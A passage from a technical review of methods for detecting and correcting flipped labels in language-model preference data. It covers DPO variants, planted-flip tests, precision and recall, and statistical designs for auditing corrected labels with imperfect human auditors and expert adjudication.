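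This explanation fits the two smaller models less well than the 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, where RE-PO averaged 44.0% and conservative DPO 45.5%. On the smaller models, RE-PO scored 5 to 7 points higher than conservative DPO, so the two methods were not behaving in exactly the same way.

The starting models and data also differ. Cao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on responses sampled from those same models. Cho and colleagues started with models that had been through simpler fine-tuning, and used responses from other models. A weaker starting model could make RE-PO's posteriors less accurate.

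RE-PO's largest gains also depend on its settings. The 7.0-point gain for Mistral used a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points. Two of the slower update rates gave raw win rates slightly below ordinary DPO's. Without tuning, a gain of 2 or 3 points may be more realistic.

### Why a higher win rate does not show that the labels are right

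A win rate measures a trained model's answers. Correcting labels also changes how strongly each pair influences the model and how quickly the model moves away from its starting point. Either change can improve the answers even if many of the corrections are wrong.

PLC-DPO provides the clearest example. In tests with planted flips, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* found that the share of PLC-DPO's correction that landed on flipped labels equaled the flip rate, as if it had chosen pairs at random. RW-DPO targeted the flips better than chance, yet the average win rates were 54.0% and 54.1%, so you couldn't tell from them that one method was correcting the right labels more often. However, the researchers had to reconstruct PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, and Cho and colleagues found better targeting on a larger model.

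The same experiment measured how often each trained model ranked clean held-out pairs correctly. The table averages the results over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

| Method | Win rate | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 40.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust DPO | 45.3% | 64.6% |
| PLC-DPO | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| RW-DPO | 54.1% | 63.0% |

The methods with the best win rates were the worst at predicting the clean labels, so a method can produce better answers while learning less about which response the labels prefer.

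Some of PLC-DPO's gains may come from faster training. Without planted flips, its win rate after one pass through the data was 48.5%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary DPO. After a second pass, the figures were 53.8% and 50.0%, so most of the lead disappeared once DPO had trained for longer. Cho and colleagues' main comparisons all used a single pass. With 30% planted flips, the lead grew from about 6 points after one pass to nearly 20 after two, so PLC-DPO does also protect against errors. Across the 57 settings, however, it did best on HH-Golden, which should have few wrong labels to correct.

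A judge can also share the correction method's biases. If both favour long responses, the method will tend to reverse labels that prefer short ones, training on the result will produce longer answers, and the judge will rate those answers as better. Using a different judge is a partial safeguard. When Cho and colleagues replaced their reward model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO still beat ordinary DPO, with a win rate of 56.75%, but ROPO's was nearly the same at 56.5%.

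*RLTHF* shows what can go wrong when researchers treat a higher win rate as proof of better labels. It tested a method in which a language model labels most pairs and people label the hardest 6–7%. The main experiments used the reversed labels both as ground truth and in place of the people's answers. The method's reward model matched those labels on 89.6% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs.

On HH-RLHF, DPO on labels from the method's reward model won 58.1% of comparisons, while DPO on the ground truth won 55.7%. If win rates measured label accuracy, an imperfect copy of the correct labels could not beat them. The researchers attribute the result to noise and bias remaining in the human data, which would mean that the reversed labels were not a reliable ground truth.

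Yeh and Li acknowledge the same limitation in PrefCleanBench. Without verified labels, they could measure whether cleaning improved the trained model, but not how many bad pairs each method found or how many good ones it wrongly flagged. They suggest building a benchmark with some human-verified labels.

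## How well do these methods find errors that were planted on purpose?

In a planted-flip test, experimenters reverse some labels on purpose, then compare them with the labels a method flags. This can show whether the method corrected the right labels, which a win rate cannot show.

*Recall* is the share of planted flips that the method flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged labels that are planted flips. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are planted flips, and a method flags 25 labels, 15 of which are planted flips. Recall is 75% and precision is 60%. Reversing all 25 would remove 15 errors and create 10, leaving 15 wrong labels instead of 20. Reversing the flagged labels would increase the number of errors if precision were below 50%.

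Both numbers depend on how suspect a label must look before the method flags it. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on this cut-off. It is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen flipped pair as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### What a single label can reveal

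Even a perfect model of people's preferences would miss some flips. In the Bradley–Terry model, a correct label sometimes favours the weaker response by chance, so it can look just like a flip.

The best rule is to suspect any label that marks the weaker response as preferred. When flipped and correct labels are equally common, the rule's error rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|), the limit given earlier from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. This is 12% at a margin of 2. For the running-routine pair, whose average margin is 0.0027, the error rate would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

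Precision falls when flips are less common. With 20% of labels flipped and a margin of 2, the rule would catch 88% of the flips, but 35% of the labels it flagged would already be correct. At a margin of 1, about 60% of the flagged labels would already be correct, so reversing none of them would be better than reversing them all.

Finding every flip is much harder than finding most of them, because each additional pair is another chance to make a mistake. The expected number of mistakes among n pairs with margin d is n/(1 + e^d). For 20,000 pairs, that is about 950 mistakes at a margin of 3, about 130 at a margin of 5, and about one at a margin of 10. The expected number stays below one only if e^d exceeds roughly n, so finding every flip takes margins of about log n. People's preferences do not get stronger as a dataset grows, and the paper proves that if a fixed share of pairs has limited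 margins, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as n increases.

The margin also limits AUROC. If every pair had the same known margin d, the best possible AUROC would be σ(d), which is 0.73 when d = 1 and 0.95 when d = 3.

### Simulated flips on clear-cut pairs

The same paper simulated annotators who make mistakes only on easy pairs, for example by clicking the wrong button. The researchers flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs whose true margin was above a threshold. They counted a label as flagged by RW-DPO if its weight fell below 1. PLC-DPO never marks a label as flipped, so they counted a label as flagged if "flipped" was its most probable state. The last column shows a simpler method that discards the pairs it fits worst. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

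| Smallest margin among flipped pairs | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70%, 83% | 95%, 30% | 73%, 82% |
| 2.5 | 87%, 87% | 98%, 32% | 86%, 89% |
| 3.5 | 95%, 91% | 99%, 35% | 94%, 95% |
| 4.5 | 98%, 94% | 100%, 37% | 98%, 97% |

PLC-DPO found almost every flip, but it also flagged nearly two correct labels for each flip. RW-DPO missed more flips at the lower thresholds but flagged far fewer correct labels. The discarding method was about as accurate as RW-DPO, so finding these flips did not require a method that can reverse labels.

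With settings that allow full reversals, RW-DPO reversed 27% of the flips at the lowest threshold and 85% at the highest, and between 98% and 99% of those reversals were right. Corrections can therefore be accurate when the errors are obvious, but many errors remain. The main results also benefited from using correct labels for a fifth of the pairs to choose each method's settings. Real projects usually lack such labels.

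Flips that follow a pattern are a more serious problem. In the simulation described earlier, where an irrelevant feature made flips more likely, no method, including RW-DPO, recovered the true preference direction once 40% of the labels were flipped. If the features were spread evenly in all directions, an error of about 58 degrees, as in that simulation, would put about a third of pairs in the wrong order. A method would then flag many correct labels because they contradict its wrong ranking.

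### Random flips in language-model data

RW-DPO was much less accurate in the paper's language-model experiment, which planted random flips among 19,852 pairs. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose labels are based on AI ratings.

| Planted flips | Recall | Other labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

Flagging labels at random would give a precision equal to the flip rate, so RW-DPO did better than chance. It still missed about 70% of the flips. At a flip rate of 20%, it flagged about 1,220 planted flips and 1,810 other labels. Reversing all of them would have added a net 590 or so errors, if the original labels are counted as correct. RW-DPO only down-weighted these labels, which limited the harm from false alarms.

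Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.731 for PLC-DPO with 20% random flips. That equals the best possible score if every pair had a margin of 1, though real datasets mix easy and hard pairs. The flip weight averaged 0.473 on planted flips and 0.197 on other pairs. Because there are four times as many other pairs, planted flips received only about 38% of the total flip weight.

This is still nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, whereas *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* found that PLC-DPO's corrections landed on flips no more often than chance. The timing of the measurements may explain the difference. Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights over a single pass, as the model saw each pair for the first time. The other paper recalculated the weights from a model that had already trained on every flip twice and may have memorised many of the flips.

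PLC-DPO did worse in a second test, which Cho and colleagues call "hard-pair" corruption. Its AUROC was 0.293 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.368 with 10%, 0.493 with 20% and 0.592 with 30%. At the two lowest rates, planted flips usually looked less suspect than other labels. This could happen if the reversed labels matched the model's existing preferences. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the average flip weight rose from 0.265 to 0.470 as they added more flips. That shows the method responds to noise in the dataset as a whole, but correcting the noise also requires identifying which labels are wrong.

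A high flip weight can also indicate a tie. In the earlier test with equally rated responses, the flip weight distinguished those pairs from others with an AUROC of 0.659, slightly better than the 0.619 for PLC-DPO's tie weight, which was designed to detect ties.

### Recovering an annotator's reliability

Cao and colleagues tested whether RE-PO could recover an annotator's reliability. They gave each simulated annotator a copy of UltraFeedback, added noise at controlled rates, and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With one annotator, the estimated reliability closely followed the true value as the noise increased. With two, the estimate stayed steady for the unaltered copy and fell along with the true reliability for the noisy copy.

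Estimating an average is easier than finding individual errors. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and every one of their labels gets a posterior of 0.8, the estimated reliability is correct, but the posteriors can't be used to tell which labels were flipped. The two-annotator test also favoured RE-PO because the model saw an unaltered label for every pair as well as the noisy one. The simulated annotators differed only in how often they erred, while real annotators also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. The "true" reliability was agreement with labels from GPT-4o, so any mistake by GPT-4o was counted as correct.

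### Estimating the flip rate without clean labels

Robust DPO and UDPO need the overall flip rate as an input. Two papers from November 2026 estimate such a rate without using any labels known to be correct, but neither tested its method on language-model preference data.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *label-swap audit*, which examines a trained classifier. For each training example, the audit calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each of the network's parameters would affect the loss. It keeps the gradient's pattern and ignores its overall size. It then finds the other class whose typical pattern is most similar, gives the example that class's label, and recalculates the pattern. If the example fits its new class better than its old one, the audit flags the original label.

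The share of flagged examples is the estimated error rate:

estimate = true error rate × recall / precision

The audit's estimate of the share of wrong labels is too low when recall is below precision. In a set of small photographs with human labels, 39.4% of the labels were wrong, but the audit estimated about 29% because its recall was 72% and its precision 97%. Li and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound because the flags were usually precise but incomplete.

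Their results also show how memorisation can hide errors. After two passes through the same photographs, the classifier's predictions differed from 39.5% of its training labels, almost exactly the true error rate. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, because the classifier had learned the wrong labels too. Correction methods that rely on a model's predictions can miss errors for the same reason.

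The audit was less effective on text, with an average AUROC of 0.723 compared with 0.949 on images. Preference data may be harder still, because pairs labelled "the first response is better" may have nothing in common if the responses are in random order, whereas photographs labelled "cat" share visible features. It is unclear whether the gradients of such pairs would form the typical patterns that the audit needs.

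*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise preferences about crystals. Researchers in materials science and physics compared diagrams of the crystals' electronic structure and chose the one they preferred. The model gives each crystal a reward and, like UDPO, sets the probability of a recorded label to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability and ε is the flip rate.

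Pairs with large margins provide most of the information about the flip rate ε. If the fitted model gives almost certain predictions for a group of pairs but 5% of the labels contradict them, flipped labels can explain the contradictions but close calls cannot. Pairs with small margins are ambiguous. As in the earlier example, A could win 74% of comparisons because people prefer it 74% of the time, or because they prefer it 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped. The method also needs ε to be below one half, because otherwise a solution with every preference reversed and a flip rate of 1 − ε would fit equally well.

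The reward network could fit its training labels almost perfectly, which would make the flip rate, ε, look close to zero. Okabe and colleagues therefore divided the comparisons into five parts, trained on four and estimated ε on the fifth. They calculated a posterior distribution for ε and estimated that about 5% of 3,504 votes were flipped. To check the estimator, they took 2,714 comparisons labelled by a numerical formula and reversed 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. This tests the estimator only on the kind of noise the model assumes. If many experts shared a misconception, the reward network would learn it as a preference, and ε would not include the resulting errors.

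### Checking with a second model

A second model can check labels that contain no planted errors. Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO's flip weight with the judgments of a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The flip weight predicted where the reward model disagreed with the labels, with an AUROC of 0.779, and tended to be higher where the disagreement was stronger (rank correlation 0.561).

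The flip weight predicted these disagreements better than it identified planted flips, for which its AUROC was 0.731. A preference shared by both models could produce this difference, although the comparison is loose because the two tests used different pairs.

The overall disagreement rate of 22.9% does not show whether the labels or the reward model contain more of the errors either. If 10% of labels were wrong and the reward model erred independently on 15% of pairs, the two would disagree on 22% of pairs. Swapping the two error rates gives the same figure.

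Most of the win rates in the PLC-DPO paper also come from the same reward model, so the two results are not independent evidence. If the reward model and PLC-DPO share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses, that bias could improve both results even if no correction were right.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* used the same judge for its win rates, but it avoided this problem when measuring flagging by checking the flags against the planted flips themselves. Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to compare answers, not to check the labels.

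### Why natural errors are harder to find

Random flips hit easy pairs in proportion to their share of the dataset, whereas people probably make more mistakes on close calls. Li and colleagues tested how much this kind of difference affects an audit, using photographs of 1,000 species. The audit found 97% of the errors when they replaced labels with a random species, but only 49% when they used a related species. The gap was similar for human mistakes in a dataset with 100 classes, where the audit found 54% of the errors that confused classes from different groups and 28% of those that confused classes within the same group.

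Random errors were also easier to find than real human errors on another image dataset. A simple score based on the classifier's loss had an AUROC of 0.93 when 20% of the labels were random errors, but 0.84 when about 17% were real human errors. The label-swap audit had an AUROC of 0.995 for the random errors and 0.972 for the human errors.

Natural errors can also follow a pattern that a model learns as if it were correct. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors that depended on the content of each example. One method it tested, Docta-R, corrects labels that conflict with those of similar examples. On images, 85% of its changes were right when the errors were random and 68% when they depended on content. The share of wrong labels left in the dataset was 10% with random errors and 24% with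 content-dependent ones.

Correction can make a dataset worse. On a two-label source-code dataset with 20% content-dependent errors, Docta-R left 39% of the labels wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, Relabeler, left 19.9% wrong, almost no improvement, but it reduced the errors from 20% to 1.7% on a dataset of news headlines labelled as clickbait or not. A method's results on one dataset can therefore be a poor guide to its results on another, even when the error rate and the number of possible labels are the same.

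Planted flips are a reasonable stand-in for slips like the study-advice label, where one response is clearly better, but a much poorer one for the mistakes of an annotator who overlooks factual errors in confident answers. A harder test would reverse labels mainly on close pairs, or mainly on pairs where the shorter response had won.

### Errors among the "clean" labels

Tests that plant flipped labels in real data usually count every unaltered label as correct. If some of those labels are wrong, flagging them lowers a method's measured precision. Some planted flips also turn a wrong label into a right one, and leaving those alone lowers the method's measured recall.

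Suppose 15% of the original labels are wrong, and experimenters reverse 20 of every 100 at random. About 17 of those reversals create an error and 3 remove one. Among the other 80 labels, 12 are wrong. A perfect detector would flag the 29 labels that are now wrong, but scored against the 20 reversals, it would have a recall of 85%, a precision of 59% and an AUROC of 0.85. If experimenters reversed only 10 of every 100 labels, its precision would be 39%.

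RW-DPO's precision of 24–50% may therefore partly reflect natural errors in UltraFeedback. Cho and colleagues similarly warn that the unaltered pairs in tests of PLC-DPO can include annotation errors and ambiguous cases. Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating the original labels themselves, as Gao and colleagues did with a reward model, but those labels contain no human mistakes. With human labels, people have to judge the flagged pairs again to separate natural errors from false alarms.

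## How can people audit corrected labels when the auditors also make mistakes?

In an audit, people judge a sample of pairs again without knowing what the correction did to them. Their mistakes can distort the result, especially when wrong labels are rare. If auditors are right 90% of the time and every label they check is correct, they will still call about 10% wrong. A simple formula removes this distortion if the organisers know how accurate the auditors are. If they don't, experts can judge part of the sample, and the organisers can use those judgments to adjust the results for the rest.

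### Designing the audit

The organisers of an audit fix a written protocol before anyone judges a pair. In it, they define the true preference, including, for example, whether truthfulness outweighs helpfulness. They also specify which tools auditors may use and how many pairs they will judge. Auditors need to be able to call a pair a tie, because sometimes neither label is right, as in the running-routine pair. The organisers can then report ties separately instead of counting them as right or wrong reversals.

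Good instructions and tools can make a large difference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run any code, but to make the final judgement themselves. To test this protocol, they had the same annotators curate three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then used each set to improve a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response should contain, and to 74.2 under the full protocol. These scores are only indirect evidence about the labels, but they suggest that auditors without tools would miss many errors. A language model drafted the notes, so in an audit they could steer auditors toward a model's answer.

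The auditors judge two random samples, one from the reversed pairs and one from the unreversed pairs. They use the reversed sample to estimate the correction's precision. To estimate recall, they also need the unreversed sample, because any flipped labels that the correction missed are among the unreversed pairs.

The organisers mix the two samples and hide the original labels, the new labels and the model's margins from the auditors. They put the two responses in each pair in random order, so that an auditor who tends to choose the first response does not systematically favour either the old or the new label. Auditors record every verdict before seeing any of the labels. The published results should include uncertainty intervals, because a few hundred audited pairs may represent tens of thousands.

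### A worked example

Suppose a method reverses 10,000 of 100,000 labels. Auditors judge 400 reversed pairs and 400 unreversed pairs. They agree with 300 of the reversals (75%) and contradict 72 of the unreversed labels (18%). Assume for now that there are no ties and that the auditors are right 90% of the time on every kind of pair.

Let t be the share of reversals that were right. Auditors agree with 90% of the right reversals and, by mistake, with 10% of the wrong ones:

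observed = 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (observed − 0.1) / 0.8

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* and use it to adjust the results of imperfect medical tests. Here it gives a precision of (0.75 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 81%, so about 8,125 reversals corrected a flipped label and the other 1,875 created one.

The same formula applies to the unreversed labels, where t is the share that are flips. It gives t = (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 10%, so about 9,000 of the 90,000 labels are still flipped. The dataset therefore had 8,125 + 9,000 = 17,125 wrong labels before the correction and 1,875 + 9,000 = 10,875 after it. The method found 47% of the original wrong labels.

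The table compares these estimates with the ones that the organisers would get by treating every verdict as correct.

| | Verdicts treated as correct | Adjusted for auditors' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 81% |
| Flips the method missed | 16,200 | 9,000 |
| Recall | 32% | 47% |
| Wrong labels before correction | 23,700 | 17,125 |
| Wrong labels after correction | 18,700 | 10,875 |

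The unadjusted figures overstate the remaining errors by more than 70% and make the method look worse than it was. Most of the difference comes from the pairs whose labels were not reversed. Nine out of ten of those labels are correct, so if auditors wrongly object to even a small share of them, thousands of correct labels appear to be flipped.

The adjustment also widens the intervals, because dividing by 0.8 magnifies the sampling error. For precision, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) / 0.8, or about 5 percentage points. The margin for the unreversed labels is similar, at 4.7 points, but it applies to 90,000 pairs, so the number of missed flips could range from about 4,800 to 13,200. That puts recall between roughly 38% and 63%.

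The net benefit of the correction is much more certain. The number of wrong labels fell by 8,125 − 1,875 = 6,250, give or take about 1,100, and this figure does not depend on the unreversed sample. An audit of this size can therefore show that a correction helped without showing how many errors it missed. Judging 1,600 unreversed pairs instead of 400 would halve the uncertainty about that number.

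### Measuring the auditors' accuracy

All these estimates assume that auditors are right 90% of the time. The next table shows the estimates from the same verdicts under other assumptions.

| Assumed accuracy | Precision | Missed flips | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 86% | 3,900 | 69% |
| 90% | 81% | 9,000 | 47% |
| 95% | 78% | 13,000 | 37% |

If we assume that the auditors are 80% accurate, the estimated number of missed flips is negative. Auditors who are wrong 20% of the time should contradict at least 20% of the labels, but these auditors contradicted 18%, which suggests that they are more than 80% accurate.

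Auditors may also be better at accepting correct labels than at spotting wrong ones. If they accept a correct label with probability a and contradict a wrong one with probability b, the formula becomes:

share of wrong labels = (share contradicted − (1 − a)) / (a + b − 1)

Both probabilities can differ between the two samples. A method usually reverses labels that conflict strongly with its model's predictions, and many of those pairs may be easy to judge, while the unreversed pairs include more that are hard to judge. The organisers should therefore measure accuracy separately for each sample.

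#### Golden questions

One way to measure accuracy is to mix in *golden questions*, pairs with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these pairs should have clear answers and look like ordinary ones. If a pair's answer is debatable, a careful annotator's choice can look like a guess. If golden questions stand out, annotators may answer them more carefully than the rest.

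The researchers choose as candidates the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that human experts then screen them. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. For an audit, the reward model should at least not be the model that made the corrections.

In an experiment with 90 paid annotators, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared these golden questions with questions that told people which answer to choose. For each type, they compared accuracy on ordinary pairs between annotators who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The difference was larger for the golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful annotators.

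An audit needs more golden questions than the few tens to a hundred that Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest, because the formula requires a precise estimate of the auditors' accuracy. If auditors get 90 out of 100 right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. In the worked example, each point changes the estimate of missed flips by about 900, so this margin alone makes the estimate uncertain by more than 5,000 flips in either direction. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 answers to golden questions, pooled across the auditors.

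Clear-cut golden questions can also make auditors look more accurate than they are on disputed pairs. Suppose the auditors get 95% of the golden questions right but only 90% of the audited pairs. If the organisers used the 95% figure for the audited pairs, they would estimate 13,000 missed flips instead of 9,000, and a recall of 37% instead of 47%, making the correction look worse than it is.

Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when annotators earn a bonus for passing the test, those who want to save effort can work closer and closer to the pass mark as the number of golden questions grows. Organisers should therefore not assume that auditors who pass are much better than the test requires.

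#### Repeated pairs and expert checks

Another method is to show an auditor the same pair twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a model in which an annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and guesses on the others. Even an attentive annotator may change their mind, which happens with probability δ/2. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then:

P(same answer) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

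If an annotator repeats their answer 86% of the time and never changes their mind when paying attention, η is 72%. If they change their mind 5% of the time when paying attention, so that δ is 0.1, the same repeat rate gives an η of 80%. Repeated pairs alone cannot show which value of δ is right.

An auditor can also be consistent without being accurate. One who always prefers the longer response would give the same answer every time and still make many mistakes. Consistency on repeated pairs still puts an upper limit on accuracy. If an auditor judges each pair afresh and gives the same answer on 82% of repeats, their accuracy can be at most 90%, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It could be much lower if some of their mistakes are consistent.

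The organisers could also compare auditors with an expert, but this works poorly on close calls. Let p be the probability that an attentive annotator prefers the first response, and p_e the probability that the expert does. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, the two agree with probability:

P(agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

On a clear pair, where an annotator who always pays attention and the expert each have a 95% chance of preferring response A, they agree about 90% of the time. On a close pair, where each has a 60% chance, they agree only 52% of the time, close to the 50% for someone who guesses. The researchers calculated that telling careful annotators from careless ones would take 100 to 500 checked pairs per person in three of the four preference datasets they studied.

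Close calls cause the same trouble for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If auditors are right only 60% of the time on a group of pairs, the formula divides by 0.2 instead of 0.8, which makes the margin of error about four times wider. Letting auditors call a tie gives more information than forcing them to choose.

### Sending some audited pairs to experts

Experts can rule on a random part of the audit sample to measure how accurate auditors are on the disputed pairs, which golden questions and repeated pairs cannot measure directly. Partially Adjudicated Design-Based Supervised Learning (PA-DSL), a method from *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026), combines the experts' rulings with ordinary human labels and a model's predictions.

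The method uses three nested samples. An automatic classifier scores every item in the dataset. Ordinary annotators label a random sample of those items, and experts adjudicate a random part of that sample. The chance of selection may vary from item to item, but the researchers must set it in advance and record it. Here π is the probability that an item enters the audit, and ρ is the probability that an audited item goes to an expert.

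PA-DSL then makes two corrections. The first estimates what the expert would say about each audited item:

M = μ + (V/ρ)(A − μ)

Here μ is the expert's ruling as predicted from the ordinary annotators' labels, the classifier's score and other features of the item, and A is the actual ruling. V is 1 if an expert adjudicated the item and 0 otherwise, so an item without a ruling keeps its prediction.

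The second correction extends the result to the whole dataset:

Y = g + (R/π)(M − g)

The prediction g uses only information available for every item, so it leaves out the annotators' labels. R is 1 for audited items and 0 for the rest. The average of Y over all items estimates the share that the experts would label positive. Researchers can also use Y in a regression, for example to see whether that share depends on item length.

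The known probabilities keep bad predictions from biasing the result. If an item has a one in four chance of going to an expert, V/ρ is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. So M averages μ + (A − μ) = A, however inaccurate μ is. The same reasoning applies to g and π. The accuracy of the predictions affects only how precise the estimate is.

#### How well the method worked

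Chew and Williams tested PA-DSL on simulated datasets of 50,000 items, with 10% of items audited and 10% or 25% of those adjudicated. They estimated a regression slope whose true value was 1. Treating the classifier's scores or the ordinary labels as correct gave slopes that were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Combining two annotators' labels did not fix this because difficult items tended to mislead both. The PA-DSL intervals contained the true value 94–96% of the time.

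Using only the adjudicated items also gave reliable intervals, but left the other human labels unused. PA-DSL reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest of three scenarios and 10% in the middle one. It made almost no difference in the hardest scenario, where annotators were least reliable and experts reviewed the fewest items.

Both the prediction μ and the adjustment for the experts' actual rulings matter in the first correction. Without the adjustment, the intervals contained the true slope only 26% of the time in the middle scenario. When the researchers used the rulings alone, the typical error was more than twice as large as with the full method.

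They also estimated the overall share of positive items, which is closer to what an audit of labels measures. The true share was about 43%. In the middle scenario, even the ordinary labels gave nearly the right share on average, because false positives and false negatives almost cancelled out, but the intervals computed from those labels were far too narrow. With two annotators' labels combined, the intervals contained the true share 57% of the time, compared with 95% for PA-DSL. Auditors' mistakes are less likely to cancel out when few labels are wrong. Auditors who are right 90% of the time would report a true share of 43% as 44%, but a true share of 10% as 18%.

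A second test used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowd workers had checked for personal attacks. PA-DSL's typical error was 15% lower than the error from using adjudicated labels alone. However, no expert had judged these comments. The researchers applied the Dawid–Skene model to labels from a separate group of crowd workers and treated the result as the truth.

The method assumes that the experts' rulings are correct under the chosen protocol. In another simulation, the experts were wrong 5% of the time on average, and more often when one feature of an item had a high value. The intervals contained the true slope only 78% of the time. PA-DSL can estimate what a panel would decide about the whole dataset, but it cannot show that the panel's standard is right.

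#### Applying the method to preference pairs

Chew and Williams did not test PA-DSL on preference pairs, but the method could fit the worked example. It would estimate the share of labels that are wrong after correction. The model's posterior would serve as the automatic score for all 100,000 pairs, auditors would judge 800 of them, and experts would rule on part of that sample.

A simplified calculation for the 400 unreversed pairs shows how this would replace the assumption about the auditors' accuracy. Auditors contradicted 72 of these labels and accepted 328. Suppose the experts rule on a random half of the contradicted labels and a random quarter of the accepted ones. They find that 18 of the 36 contradicted labels are wrong, along with 1 of the 82 accepted ones. Each wrong label in the first group stands for two, and the one in the second group stands for four:

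18/0.5 + 1/0.25 = 36 + 4 = 40

As before, an estimated 40 of the 400 labels (10%) are wrong. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 4.7 in the earlier calculation. This method requires 118 expert rulings, but no golden questions and no assumption about the auditors' accuracy.

The experts must review some of the labels that auditors accepted. If they reviewed only the labels that auditors contradicted, they would find 36 of the 40 wrong labels in the sample and miss 4, which represent 900 flips in the full dataset. Chew and Williams recommend sending disagreements to experts more often, but giving every audited item some chance of being sent.

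The full method could also show where the remaining errors are. For example, a regression of Y on the difference in length would show whether labels that favour the longer response are wrong more often. This would probably need a much larger audit. In Chew and Williams's simulations, auditing 10–20% of items and adjudicating 10–25% of those worked well. For 100,000 pairs, that means at least 10,000 audited pairs and 1,000 expert rulings.

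The values of Y are useful only when averaged over many pairs. In the unreversed sample, each audited pair represents 225 pairs, so π is 1/225. If g is 0.1, μ and ρ are both 0.5, and the expert rules that the label is wrong, Y is about 315. This value works as one term in an average over 90,000 pairs, but it is not a probability, and nobody could use it to decide whether to reverse that label.

### Weaknesses in real audits

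In one audit of shopping preferences, the labels were well hidden from the auditor, but the sample was too small to reveal much about the weakest labels. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, had three language models choose the better of two products for a search query. They kept 10,511 pairs on which at least one model made a consistent choice and no other model contradicted it. To check the labels, they gave 45 pairs to a fourth model, Claude Opus 5, which saw the products in random order and gave all its verdicts before the researchers revealed any labels.

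Claude agreed with 43 of the 45 labels, or 95.6%, with a 95% interval of 85.2–98.8%. Both disagreements were among the 15 pairs on which only one of the original models had made a choice. Such pairs make up 40% of the dataset, and agreement on 13 of 15 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 62% to 96%. One of the disputed queries was "christmas scarf", for which a red silk scarf and a tartan one could both be good answers.

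The sample also came only from pairs the researchers had kept, so it gives no information about the 12,350 pairs they discarded because all three models had failed to pick a winner. Similarly, an audit of reversals alone gives no information about missed flips. Xue and colleagues call the result a consistency check, not human validation. Language models may also share mistakes, so their agreement can be higher than their accuracy.

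Human auditors can lose their independence if they see the labels they are checking. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,220 sets of changes that programmers had made to instructions for AI agents. Two of the researchers then reviewed a sample, with access to the model's labels and reasons, and settled their differences by discussion. The model's labels matched this consensus in 95.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues call this figure an upper bound because the consensus started from the model's output.

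The paper treats the two reviewers' agreement before their discussion as independent evidence of reliability. But both reviewers started from the same labels, so leaving a label unchanged counted as agreement even if neither would have chosen that label without seeing it first.

If auditors in the worked example could see the current label and accepted it without thinking 30% of the time, but otherwise judged as before, they would agree with 82.5% of the reversals and contradict 12.6% of the unreversed labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would then give a precision of 91% and a recall of 76%, while the true values are 81% and 47%.

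Wu and colleagues sampled more carefully, reviewing 293 randomly chosen records and 25 others that contained labels in which the model had low confidence. Reviewers mostly added missing labels in the random sample, but almost always removed labels in the low-confidence group. Pooling the two groups would have misrepresented the typical record, so the researchers calculated the model's precision and recall from the random sample alone.

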